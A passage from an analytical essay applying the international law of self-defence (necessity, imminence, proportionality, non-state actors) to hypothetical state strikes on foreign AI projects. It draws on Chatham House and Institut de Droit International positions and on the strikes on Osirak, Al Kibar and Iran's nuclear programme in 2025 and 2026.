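The experts also disagree about whether a small attack counts as an armed attack. Wilmshurst says any use of armed force does, and Bethlehem, Greenwood and Wood all criticised the ICJ for suggesting a minimum level of force. Bethlehem argued that necessity and proportionality already keep the response to a small attack small, so the definition of an armed attack does not need to exclude it. The Institut de Droit International instead requires "a certain degree of gravity". It allows the victim of a lesser attack to take lawful counter-measures and any police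 measures strictly necessary to repel it.

The International Law Association considers it dangerous to treat "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing, because a wide definition of force prohibits more conduct, while a wide definition of armed attack permits more force in reply. If an AI system under a government's control used force to damage one foreign pumping station, Wilmshurst would let the victim respond with a small amount of force across the border. Under the Institut's resolution, the victim would probably have to stop the intrusion within its own territory.

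### What a state must try first

Principle 3 allows force only if no practical alternative is likely to end or avert the attack. Peaceful means must have failed or be unavailable. Wilmshurst adds that a court should consider the threatened state's resources, including its weapons, and its realistic chances of succeeding without using those weapons. A country with skilled hackers and close diplomatic ties to the other government may therefore have to try alternatives to force that a country without them could not.

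The principle refers to alternatives that are "likely to be effective", but under its commentary it also matters whether there is time for peaceful measures "with a reasonable chance" of success. If a threatened state thinks that an offer of joint inspections has a one-in-three chance of stopping a dangerous AI project, the offer has a reasonable chance of success but is not likely to work. Vaughan Lowe's answer to the questionnaire supports the commentary's looser test, because he asked whether an alternative was reasonably likely to succeed. Adam Roberts wanted states to pursue the alternatives if they possibly could.

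The difference matters only when time is short. If the offer takes a week and the attack is a month away, the state can make the offer and still use force afterwards. If making the offer would use up the last opportunity to act, the state could probably strike under Lowe's test, but the answer under Roberts's is less clear.

The Institut de Droit International words the test differently, allowing force when there is "no lawful alternative in practice". The word "lawful" does not let a government justify bombing a foreign AI project by arguing that secretly corrupting its training data would have broken international law. Circumstances that justify the bombing would also justify the milder intrusion, which would then be a lawful alternative.

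Lowe divided necessity into several practical questions that apply well to AI projects. One is how much force the state needs. Lowe thought that a defending army usually does not need to kill every enemy soldier, because it can stop once ordinary policing could handle what remains. Likewise, a state defending itself against an AI system would not have to destroy every chip that could run it. Lowe expected the state to keep reassessing how much force it needed during the operation, so a plan to bomb for three nights regardless of what the first night achieved would be hard to defend.

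He also asked whether the threatened state itself needs to act. It does not need to strike if the government hosting the dangerous project is willing and able to shut it down, or if another state is about to deal with it. Force may be directed at whoever controls the attack, but not at a government merely because it failed to prevent the attack.

In his 2021 book on necessity and proportionality in self-defence, Chris O'Meara makes a similar division between general and specific necessity. Lowe's points about timing and about who should act belong to general necessity, and the choice of target belongs to specific necessity. A state can pass the general test and fail the specific one. For example, an AI system might be about to attack, with nothing short of force able to stop it. Bombing the power station next to its data centre might be necessary if the system would then shut down, and could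 even kill fewer people than bombing the data centre. If the data centre has its own generators, the same strike would not stop the attack and would fail the specific test.

Warbrick drew on the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a stricter test of necessity when governments kill people, and regarded futility as the clearest sign that an action was unnecessary. That is a serious difficulty for strikes on AI projects, because copies of the model weights may survive elsewhere. A government would have to show that destroying one building would delay the attack for long enough to matter.

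### Irreversible emergency and the evidence for it

Under Principle 4, a state may strike first only if further delay would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. Wilmshurst calls this a circumstance of "irreversible emergency". In her account, a state may consider not only timing but also how grave the attack would be, the attacker's capabilities, whether the attack would come without warning, where the threatened country lies and whether the other side has attacked before. Several of these factors would help a state justify striking first if it feared a catastrophic attack by an AI system, which might come within seconds and from anywhere.

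The Chatham House principles still require an imminent attack. Wilmshurst rejects force against dangers that have "not yet crystallized", because nobody could judge afterwards whether the force was lawful. If a state destroys an AI project five years before it could do harm, there will never be an attack to check the state's claim against.

Some participants would have gone further. Bethlehem compared an imminent attack to the crime of attempt, which a person commits on taking the last or critical step of preparation. He made an exception for an early step that raised the danger enough to make immediate action necessary. For weapons of mass destruction, he favoured a separate concept of catastrophic attack, under which a state might act once the attack was reasonably foreseeable. Gow also thought some risks would be too great to leave alone even where doubt remained.

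A state that wanted to bomb an AI project could invoke Bethlehem's exception by claiming that the start of a huge training run was the decisive early step. Warbrick gave the best reply to this kind of argument. In his view, the unprecedented scale of possible damage that states faced during the Cold War did not override the Charter's ban on force. He thought the Security Council should deal with such dangers, and that a state should act alone only when there was a definite prospect of attack. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which had heard evidence from Bethlehem, accepted that imminence might need rethinking because of weapons of mass destruction, but urged the government to be very cautious.

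The published principles settle somewhere between these positions. Gravity helps to show that an attack is imminent, but it cannot replace imminence.

The Institut de Droit International is stricter, requiring an attack to be "manifestly imminent" and leaving other threats to the Security Council. In *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, the report that prepared the Institut's resolution, Roucounas (2007) gives a reason for reading Article 51 narrowly. The first proposals for the Charter had no provision on self-defence. Delegates added one in 1945 to cover the period before the Security Council could act, which suggests to him that they meant it as an exception to the ban on force. He also observes that nearly everyone who has used armed force since then, lawfully or not, has claimed to be acting under Article 51.

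Bethlehem's 2012 principles loosen the test again, though only for attacks by armed groups. The factors include the immediacy and probability of the attack, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether the state will have later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. The state does not need to know where the attack will happen or what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Rona and Wala (2013), who worked for the American organisation Human Rights First, rejected the principles as a radical rewriting of the law.

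The factor about later opportunities is the closest any of these texts comes to the argument for striking an AI project before it is finished. But Bethlehem was writing about groups that were already fighting, and he did not propose that losing the chance to act later could by itself make research count as an attack.

All the approaches depend on evidence, and the twelve participants agreed more closely about that. Lowe wanted facts that showed a plain probability of attack. Greenwood would accept reasonable suspicion, but only with real evidence that would persuade a neutral observer as well as someone already inclined to believe it. Shaw doubted that the criminal standard of proof could work and preferred to ask what was reasonable given the knowledge available at the time. Berman insisted that a government's sincerity could never be enough, though he would allow governments some latitude.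 Bethlehem also wanted a high threshold but thought the ICJ was badly wrong to refuse states any discretion.

According to Wilmshurst, the more far-reaching and irreversible an action is, the more a state should accept the burden of showing that the facts justify it. The state should publish its evidence where it reasonably can and have proper internal procedures for checking intelligence. Bombing a large AI project in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely far-reaching, so the burden would be very heavy. A forecast by the attacker's own AI companies, which compete with the target, would be unlikely to persuade Greenwood's neutral observer.

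### Proportionate to what

Principle 5 sets two requirements for proportionality. The first limits force to what is needed to stop the attack, and Wilmshurst regards it as another way of looking at necessity. The second requires a state to weigh the physical and economic consequences of its force against the expected harm. Wilmshurst is less confident about this requirement, which she introduces as something that proportionality "has been said to mean in addition".

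Economic harm therefore does not give a state the right to use force, but the economic harm that a strike causes can make the strike unlawful. If a state destroys a data centre that also processes a region's bank payments and hospital records, the losses to those customers count against the strike's proportionality.

Wilmshurst rejects judging proportionality by simply comparing the force used with the harm the victim has already suffered. That test could justify revenge, since a state that had lost a thousand people could claim a thousand lives in return. It could also stop a state from using enough force to defend itself, because the first raid in an invasion may kill very few. The International Law Association likewise treats force used as punishment or revenge as illegal.

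The questionnaire shows there was little agreement behind the principle. Suppose a hostile government is about to use an AI system to cut off its neighbour's electricity for several weeks by physically destroying equipment, and the neighbour expects about 200 deaths. The only way to stop the system in time is to destroy a complex in the middle of a city, which would kill about 2,000 people.

Nicholas Wheeler defined proportionality as using no more force than the defence requires. The strike passes his test because nothing smaller would work. Lowe applied the same test but also required the force to be proportionate to the threat, and the strike fails that second requirement. His example of disproportionate force was heavy bombing of a naval base to prevent the enemy from landing a dozen soldiers on an empty island. Greenwood would probably reject the strike as well, because he asked whether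 the force was manifestly excessive in relation to the threat or to the value of what the state was protecting. The word "manifestly" gives governments some room in closer cases.

Gerry Simpson took proportionality to mean that the attack and the response are similar in scale. The strike fails that test. He recognised a drawback of this view, that a state may need more force to stop an attack than the attack involved. Comparing the response with the wider threat would solve that problem, but he feared it would leave no difference between proportionality and necessity.

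Shaw was willing to make that comparison. He would measure the response against the whole threat that an attack represents, including the attacker's aims. In the hypothetical case, he would want to know whether the blackout was the entire plan or the start of an invasion. If tanks were waiting at the border, the expected harm would be far greater than 200 deaths and the strike might be lawful.

Berman also compared the response with the threat, and thought the hard part was describing the threat honestly. He thought, for example, that self-defence could not have covered invading Iraq and replacing its government, even if someone argued that nothing else would deal with the danger its weapons posed to states such as Israel. Governments that fear superintelligence could easily make the same mistake by treating a rival's whole technology industry as the threat when the danger comes from one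 system.

Bethlehem thought the Security Council had in practice roughly compared the damage on each side. He wanted the test to be both backward-looking and forward-looking. A state already under attack should consider the harm being done and what it needs to do to stop the attack. Before an attack begins, it should consider the scale of the threatened attack and the force needed to meet it. This is the most useful version for AI projects, because any strike made in time would come before there was damage to measure.

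Warbrick regarded it as unresolved whether a response must be proportionate to the damage done and threatened, to what is needed to end the attack, or to what is needed to prevent another one if the attacker gives no satisfactory guarantees. The last standard would allow much more force than the others. Under it, a state might claim the right to destroy spare chips and backup sites so that its enemy could not simply start again. Warbrick did not choose firmly between the three, but he gave a state more latitude when its survival was at stake than when the attack affected only one of its interests. An attack that caused a blackout of several weeks would normally be of the second kind.

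So most of the participants would condemn the strike in the made-up case, for different reasons. If the neighbour expected 20 million deaths instead of 200, nearly all of them would reach the opposite conclusion. The second limb would then allow almost any conventional strike, and the main restraint would be the first limb, under which the state may use no more force than it needs. A government's estimate of the expected harm, and the evidence behind it, can therefore decide the outcome.

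### Attacks by groups that no state controls

Principle 6 extends self-defence to attacks by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. This would matter if a private AI developer posed the threat. Wilmshurst requires that the attack be large-scale, that the host government be evidently unable or unwilling to deal with the group, that the government's consent be impossible to get, and that police action be insufficient. The defending state may then use force against the group, but against the government only as far as necessary to stop the attack.

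Wilmshurst argues mainly that a state is entitled to avert an attack whoever makes it. The *Caroline* dispute arose from an armed band, and the Charter does not say that an armed attack must come from a state. Many governments also supported the American action in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She admits that this precedent has a weakness, because there was already significant evidence that Afghanistan bore some responsibility for the terrorists' ability to carry on.

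Several participants thought a threatened state should ask the host government to act before using force itself. Berman thought it must first call on that government to meet its obligations. A government that was willing but unable would presumably accept help, while one that refused both to act and to accept help would show that it was unwilling. Lowe made a similar argument about a government that turned down an offer of troops. Shaw thought the host should seek assistance itself, making foreign force unnecessary. For an AI project, an obvious first step would be to offer engineers to help shut down the system.

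When the attack is imminent but has not begun, Wilmshurst lets the host government deal with the group in its own way, except in "the most compelling emergency". Warbrick, whose answer she follows closely here, expected that states would rarely be able to justify force. They would have to prove that a strike would stop the attack and that nothing else would.

In a war between states, people and infrastructure near a lawful target are exposed to some incidental harm. Berman did not think the same exposure could be assumed when the target is a group that the host government does not control. If he is right, a foreign state acting against a runaway project would have less freedom to damage the host country's power grid than in a war with that country.

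The Institut de Droit International accepted in principle that Article 51 applies to attacks by non-state actors, but gave clear answers for only two situations. A state that directs or controls the group can itself become a target, and the victim may strike a group operating from an area outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The Institut did not adopt the unable-or-unwilling condition, saying only that the host state must cooperate with the victim, and it called for further study. Bethlehem's 2012 principles included the condition and let the victim act without the host state's consent if it had a reasonable and objective basis for thinking the condition was met. This is the sharpest conflict among the expert statements, and the legality of a strike on a privately owned data centre could depend on it.

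### Which governments accept the broader readings

Governments have been more willing to accept anticipatory self-defence than the wording of Article 51 suggests. Greenwood's evidence to Parliament in 2002, which Wilmshurst reprints, listed Britain, the United States, France, other NATO members and the former Soviet Union among its supporters. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General said that Article 51 covers imminent threats. Later that year the General Assembly agreed only that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats, and did not interpret Article 51. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, insisted that the article was restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted.

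Most states rejected the 2002 American claim to a right of preventive force. That year's National Security Strategy contemplated action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". In 2004, Lord Goldsmith similarly did not require specific evidence of where terrorists would strike, but he did require the attack to be imminent. Warbrick doubted that the two positions could be distinguished in practice.

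Bethlehem's factors have influenced governments more than the Chatham House text has. The Obama administration adopted them in a legal report in December 2016. The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, did so in January 2017, and his Australian counterpart, George Brandis, followed in April. All three governments were concerned with armed groups such as Islamic State.

States disagree more openly about the unable-or-unwilling condition. The United States relied on it when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014, and Canada, Australia and Turkey made similar arguments. Mexico and Brazil have objected that it would let states use force on the territory of a country that has not attacked anyone. In 2004 the ICJ suggested, in an advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, that self-defence applies only to attacks by states. The European Union took a more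 cautious position in response. Its members recorded reservations about parts of the opinion and recognised Israel's right to defend itself, but did not say when a state may strike a group on another country's soil without that country's consent.

No government made any of these statements with AI projects in mind. The states that favour the broader readings include the United States and Britain, which both have major AI laboratories. A rule that let them strike a foreign project on a reasonable belief about its future would give every other state the same right to strike theirs.

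## What past strikes on nuclear programmes show

A court judging a strike on an AI project would also look at what governments have done in similar situations and how other governments reacted. No state has openly bombed an AI project to stop somebody from finishing it. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a bomb. In those cases too, the attacking government claimed that its rival was building something so dangerous that it had to be stopped before it was finished.

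Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts only three that aimed specifically at nuclear sites. The first was the Allies' wartime sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, before the UN Charter existed. The others were Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran twice, in June 2025 and from February 2026.

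### Osirak, 1981

On Sunday 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had promised not to make nuclear weapons. It also accepted safeguards, under which International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Israel had not joined the treaty.

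Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981) on 12 June. He said Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and was now preparing for atomic war. France had agreed to supply about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel. Iraq already had 12 kilograms and would soon receive another 24, which Blum said would give it enough for a bomb. He expected Iraq to be able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, either three or four bombs from the fuel or one a year from plutonium produced in the reactor.

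In his speech, Blum addressed both limits on self-defence, though he did not set them out as tests. On necessity, he said that Israel had spent years urging European governments to stop helping Iraq, raised the matter at the UN and asked friendly states to use their influence. On proportionality, he said that the pilots had attacked late on a Sunday, when Israel expected the workers to have left. He also said that Israel had spared two smaller Iraqi reactors because they were already running and could have released radiation. A French engineer died in the raid. Iraq reported many civilian casualties, while Blum called the loss of life minimal.

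Blum also said that Osirak was less than a month from starting up. Bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people or more. This was a good reason to strike in June rather than September if Israel was going to strike at all, but by Blum's own estimate an Iraqi bomb was still years away. Israel's best argument was that any strike on the reactor once it was running would be disproportionate, leaving Israel with no lawful defence. That argument assumes that Iraq would have built a bomb and used it, and that nothing else would have stopped it in the meantime.

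#### What other states said

Other governments disputed Israel's claim of necessity. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, noted that Israeli leaders had spoken of many months of planning and rehearsal. He thought this plainly inconsistent with Webster's "no moment for deliberation". Britain said Iraq had not attacked Israel and there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. Japan said Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. Spain objected to a state making itself "judge, party and policeman" over another.

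The United States, Israel's closest ally, condemned the raid too. Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) on 19 June that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted". She did not list them, but one was probably an appeal to France's new government, which controlled the reactor's fuel supply. François Mitterrand had become president less than three weeks before the raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis written 23 years later, agrees with Blum that Israel had tried diplomatic pressure, but Kirkpatrick's objection was that Israel had stopped too soon.

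Kirkpatrick also quoted President Reagan, who thought that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She offered this as context, not as a legal excuse. Her approach fits the position the ICJ took 22 years later, in the Oil Platforms case, that a government's sincere belief does not settle whether force was necessary.

Few of these speakers complained that the raid had been too large. The size of the attack made no difference if Israel had no right to use force at all, and the raid had hit one unfinished building.

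Blum replied that the *Caroline* test made no sense in a nuclear age. He said that applying it to a state facing nuclear destruction would be an "emasculation" of the right of self-defence, and he quoted several eminent lawyers who thought that no state had to let its enemy strike first. But those lawyers were discussing a state that might suffer a first nuclear strike, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon. Blum therefore also had to claim that building the reactor was itself part of the attack, which the lawyers he quoted had not said.

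#### The dispute over inspections

The Council also argued about whether inspectors could have caught Iraq cheating, which affects whether Israel had an alternative to force. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, said Iraq could misuse the reactor in two ways. It could remove the uranium fuel, but inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements and would easily notice any missing. Or it could surround the core with a blanket of natural uranium, which would partly turn into plutonium, perhaps as much as 8 kilograms a year. Eklund said that anyone inspecting the reactor would see the blanket.

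Blum answered with a memorandum by three French scientists. Inspectors came to a reactor of this size three or four times a year and gave notice, even of visits that were meant to be a surprise. Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and those it accepted could examine only what it had declared, so they would miss a secret plant built elsewhere. In November 1980, during its war with Iran, Iraq told the agency that inspectors could not come for the time being. Blum also quoted a newspaper's complaint that a state broke the treaty only when it diverted material, possibly just days before the material went into a bomb.

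Both men were partly right. According to Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief, recent evidence confirms that Iraq did not intend Osirak to produce plutonium for weapons. It wanted to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a better reactor outside the safeguards. So Eklund was right that this reactor was a poor route to a bomb. But after the raid Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War.

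The UN Security Council ended the debate by unanimously adopting *Resolution 487* (1981). The Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, noted that Iraq had satisfactorily applied IAEA safeguards, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions, although Uganda and others had asked for them. The resolution does not mention self-defence, necessity or proportionality, so we have to infer from the speeches which part of Israel's case failed.

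### Al Kibar, 2007

At dawn on 6 September 2007, seven Israeli warplanes destroyed a building near Al Kibar in eastern Syria. According to Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the CIA later identified the building as a nearly finished nuclear reactor that Syria had been secretly building since 2001 with North Korean help. Its design resembled a reactor that North Korea had used to make plutonium for weapons. The CIA nevertheless had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing a weapons programme, because it had not found the other facilities such a programme would need.

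Israel's evidence was stronger than in 1981 in one respect, because Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was hiding a reactor from the inspectors, whereas Iraq had declared Osirak. But Israel did not take the obvious step of publishing what it knew and having the IAEA demand access. Inspectors went to the site the year after the raid and found traces of uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Israel might have answered that publicity would have given Syria time to start the reactor or surround it with air defences, but it never had to make that argument because it did not admit to the raid at the time.

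Other states said very little. *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (2013), published on Arms Control Law, contrasts this with the general condemnation in 1981 and suggests that the facts probably showed acquiescence. If so, the law might be moving towards a right to destroy weapons programmes early.

Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) has the better answer. Silence can count as acceptance of a new rule only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and no state has to react to a legal claim that nobody has made. Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 attack on Al Kibar until March 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then said Israel had stopped Syria from developing a nuclear capability. Israel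 still did not claim self-defence. *Self-defence?*, an opinion article about the later war with Iran, lists Al Kibar among the cases in which Israel did claim it, which appears to be a mistake.

The quiet also had a political reason. JCPA's *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence* explains that Israel stayed vague in 2007 to avoid humiliating the Syrian president or provoking him into retaliating, and that Assad used the vagueness to keep his dignity. Other governments have little reason to argue about an attack that the victim plays down.

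### Iran, June 2025

Israel's next attack on a nuclear programme was much larger. On 13 June 2025 it began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. On 22 June the United States joined in and dropped very heavy bombs on Iran's underground uranium enrichment plants. The fighting lasted twelve days.

Israel and the United States both claimed self-defence for their strikes on Iran and reported them to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires. Israel said Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were an imminent threat to its existence. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

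They had some evidence. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power stations need and not far short of weapons grade. The day before the attack, the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But the American Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

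The attackers had most difficulty showing necessity, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman within days. In *The Israeli-U.S. Strikes On Iran*, Kimball (2025) calls the attacks illegal and says that Israel meant them partly to sabotage the talks. President Trump pointed out that he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that Israel attacked on day 61. The expired deadline shows only that he had lost patience, because a threatened state cannot prove that negotiation has failed by setting its own deadline.

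Some defenders of the strikes argued that Israel was not starting a war but continuing one. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups that it supported had been attacking Israel since October 2023. This argument has the advantage of relying on an armed attack that had actually happened, but the last direct Iranian attack was eight months old. The argument also does not explain the choice of targets, since the enrichment plants had played no part in those attacks. A similar weakness counted against the United States in the oil platforms case, even though it had claimed that Iran was using the platforms for military purposes.

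Another defence of the strikes was that the chance to strike would soon pass, because Iran was moving its programme deep underground and its air defences were unusually weak after earlier Israeli raids. This resembles Blum's argument about the start-up of Osirak and the argument for attacking an AI project before it is finished. These facts made June 2025 a convenient time to strike, but imminence depends on what the other side is about to do, and as far as American intelligence knew, Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

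Russia, China and many Arab states condemned Israel's attack. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not say how necessity and proportionality applied. The Security Council could not pass a resolution like the one in 1981, because this time one of the attackers could veto it.

### Iran, from February 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, in an operation the Pentagon called Epic Fury. Two days earlier a round of nuclear talks in Geneva had ended with both sides agreeing to continue. The bombing killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes also targeted the president, the military chief of staff and many military sites, and one reportedly killed nearly a hundred children at a girls' school in Minab.

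The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that the attack on Iran was plainly illegal, since Iran was negotiating and was not attacking anyone. He regards the aim of changing Iran's government as a separate violation. President Trump had named it as a goal and urged Iranians to take over their government, and Netanyahu spoke of removing the threat "posed by the terrorist regime".

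These wider aims made proportionality much harder to argue. In 1981 one could at least compare the damage to a reactor with the danger Israel said it posed. Killing a country's leaders goes far beyond disabling its nuclear plants, so it satisfies the first limb only if the government itself is the threat. Almost any amount of force might then seem necessary, because the threat would last as long as the government did. Franklin Berman had raised this problem about Iraq in his answer to the Chatham House questionnaire.

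Supporters of the operation could reply that limited force had failed and that only a different government would end the threat. Israel and the United States still considered Iran dangerous eight months after bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. The reply has some logic, but it would let a state use the failure of one unlawful attack to justify a bigger one. It also depends on a new government giving up the nuclear programme. Khachatryan thinks the killing of Khamenei may instead make Iran more determined to get a bomb.

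The attackers also cannot defend the strikes on nuclear sites separately from their other strikes. The ICJ refused to let the United States do this in the Oil Platforms case. The consequences of the strikes would count towards proportionality too. In March, Iran attacked targets in Gulf states that had not bombed it, including Amazon's data centres in the Emirates.

Several allies avoided the legal question. Khachatryan reports that Britain, France and Germany jointly called on Iran to negotiate without saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported them as action to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan fears that such responses endorse the idea that a state may attack because it expects another to develop a dangerous capability. These governments did nothing to discourage that idea, but they also took no position on whether such attacks are lawful.

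A ruling from the ICJ is unlikely. Khachatryan suggests that states consider going to the Court, but the treaty with the United States under which Iran brought the oil platforms case is no longer in force. The American veto also blocks action by the Security Council. Khachatryan sees more promise in the UN General Assembly, which can debate a use of force when the Council is deadlocked and can call it unlawful, though it cannot compel anyone to stop.

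### Whether the strikes worked

A state can hardly claim that force was necessary if the force could not have averted the threat. Several scholars have studied whether attacks on nuclear programmes delay them, and their findings give little reason to expect air strikes to avert such a threat.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the programmes only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

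They also found that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before it posed an imminent threat. International law gives strikes the least support at that stage. A lawful strike would have to wait until the threat was imminent, and by then the target state would have more facilities, more trained people and more reason to have hidden them.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on the reactor "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Iraq committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme, it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

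Supporters of Israel's raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid destroyed a reactor that was not meant to make weapons and gave Iraq a reason to pursue them. The raid would then fail the necessity test even if Iraq's later programme was dangerous, because it did not avert that danger and probably helped to cause it.

She does not think every attack has this effect. In her policy brief she suggests a state in the early stages of a nuclear programme may find rebuilding too expensive, or fail to find a supplier willing to replace what it lost. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly and has more reason to do so. In 2011 she placed Iran in that group and warned that an attack could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner.

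The European Leadership Network's *Containing the non-proliferation damage from Israel's attacks on Iran's nuclear programme* counts nine uses of force against nuclear programmes, of which only one, at Al Kibar, ended a country's nuclear ambitions. These studies count different things, which is why one has sixteen cases, another nine and another three. None can show what would have happened without the attacks. States also choose their targets, so the programmes they attacked may have been more exposed, or run by more determined governments, than the others. With so few cases, one different judgement about Iraq or Syria can change the result.

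Lawfare, a website on law and security, published a more favourable view of the American strikes of June 2025, arguing that they had set back Iran's programme and seemed to have stabilised the conflict, since a ceasefire soon followed. The second war began eight months after the ceasefire. If the attackers were right about how dangerous Iran was by then, their first campaign had gained them very little time.

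The first campaign also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. The IAEA estimated that when Israel attacked, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had been monitoring this stock. After the strikes Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and in the months that followed inspectors could not enter the bombed sites to check whether the uranium was buried there or had been moved. The attackers could be fairly sure that they had wrecked the enrichment plants, but the uranium, which mattered most, might have survived.

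The European Leadership Network points out that the inspectors' presence had not protected Iran, and other governments may decide that it is safer to reveal less. That would harm everyone who relies on inspections as an alternative to war. Eklund made a similar complaint in 1981, when he said that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor.

### What the record can prove

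Israel began three of the four episodes and launched the other jointly with the United States. Four episodes are too few to establish a rule of customary law, but they show how governments defend such attacks. In 1981 Israel said that it faced a threat to its existence, that diplomacy had failed, that time was short and that it had kept the damage small. Even when it dismissed the *Caroline* test as out of date, it claimed to meet something very like it. The attackers made several of the same claims in 2025, and governments that want to destroy an AI project would probably make them too.

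The reactions are harder to interpret. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid, nearly everyone ignored the 2007 raid, and several Western governments gave at least partial support to the attacks on Iran. This could be evidence that the law is loosening, but the differences could equally reflect who the targets were and which permanent member of the Council was involved. In 1981, Ireland told the Council that it was deeply worried by Israel's claim to a right to do the same again. Most governments have still not accepted that claim in legal terms.

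In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that fear of international criticism did not deter states, whose decisions depended instead on whether they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A condemnation like Resolution 487 would therefore probably not deter a government that truly expected a superintelligence to destroy it.

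### A reactor and a data centre

People usually compare AI projects with nuclear programmes in terms of danger, but the comparison is weaker for the factors that determine whether a strike would be necessary and proportionate.

One difference between nuclear programmes and AI projects is inspection. Eklund told the Council that about 98 per cent of the nuclear facilities his agency knew of outside the nuclear-armed states were under its safeguards. Even if imperfect, the inspections gave other governments a way to check Israel's claims, and Japan and Britain both relied on the findings. No treaty gives international inspectors the same access to data centres. A state that feared a foreign AI project could not simply take its suspicions to an agency, as Japan wanted Israel to do, and the accused government would have no clean inspection record to cite.

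Inspectors would also have less to look at in an AI project. A reactor needs uranium, which they can weigh and count, and misusing Osirak would have required a large and visible change to the building. The chips in a data centre look the same whether they are training a medical model or one that can break into military networks. The software and data differ, but the operator can change those without moving any equipment. Blum could ask why Iraq needed such highly enriched fuel and such a large reactor. The size of a data centre may raise similar questions, but a company with millions of customers could easily explain it by their demand.

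Osirak was a research reactor that had not yet started, so when Israel destroyed it, no hospital or bank lost a service. A large data centre may be serving thousands of ordinary businesses, whose losses would count under the second limb of proportionality. On the other hand, bombing a data centre releases no radiation. Israel could argue that it had to act before Osirak started because a later strike would spread radiation over Baghdad, but an attacker could not make that argument about a data centre.

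The attacker might have a different deadline with an AI project, because model weights are far easier to copy than plutonium. A country that wants ten bombs has to make enough plutonium for ten, and destroying the reactor stops production even if the existing plutonium survives. AI developers usually save copies of the weights partway through training, so they could resume an interrupted run at another site if they had enough chips. Iran's missing uranium shows how hard it is to know what has survived a strike, even when the material is heavy, radioactive and limited in quantity, and an attacker might never find out whether copies of the weights survived.

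This makes the pattern that Kreps and Fuhrmann found an even greater problem for strikes on AI projects. A strike would be most useful before training begins, when there are no weights to copy and the builders may struggle to replace their chips. But the attacker would then be bombing computers that had not yet been used for anything dangerous.

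## What attacks on data centres in 2026 show

The economic damage from a strike counts under the second limb of proportionality, but for data centres that damage used to be guesswork. According to The Intercept (2026), nobody had deliberately attacked a private company's data centre in war before March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres that autumn. The effects of these attacks give some idea of how a strike on an AI project would affect everyone else who uses the same computers.

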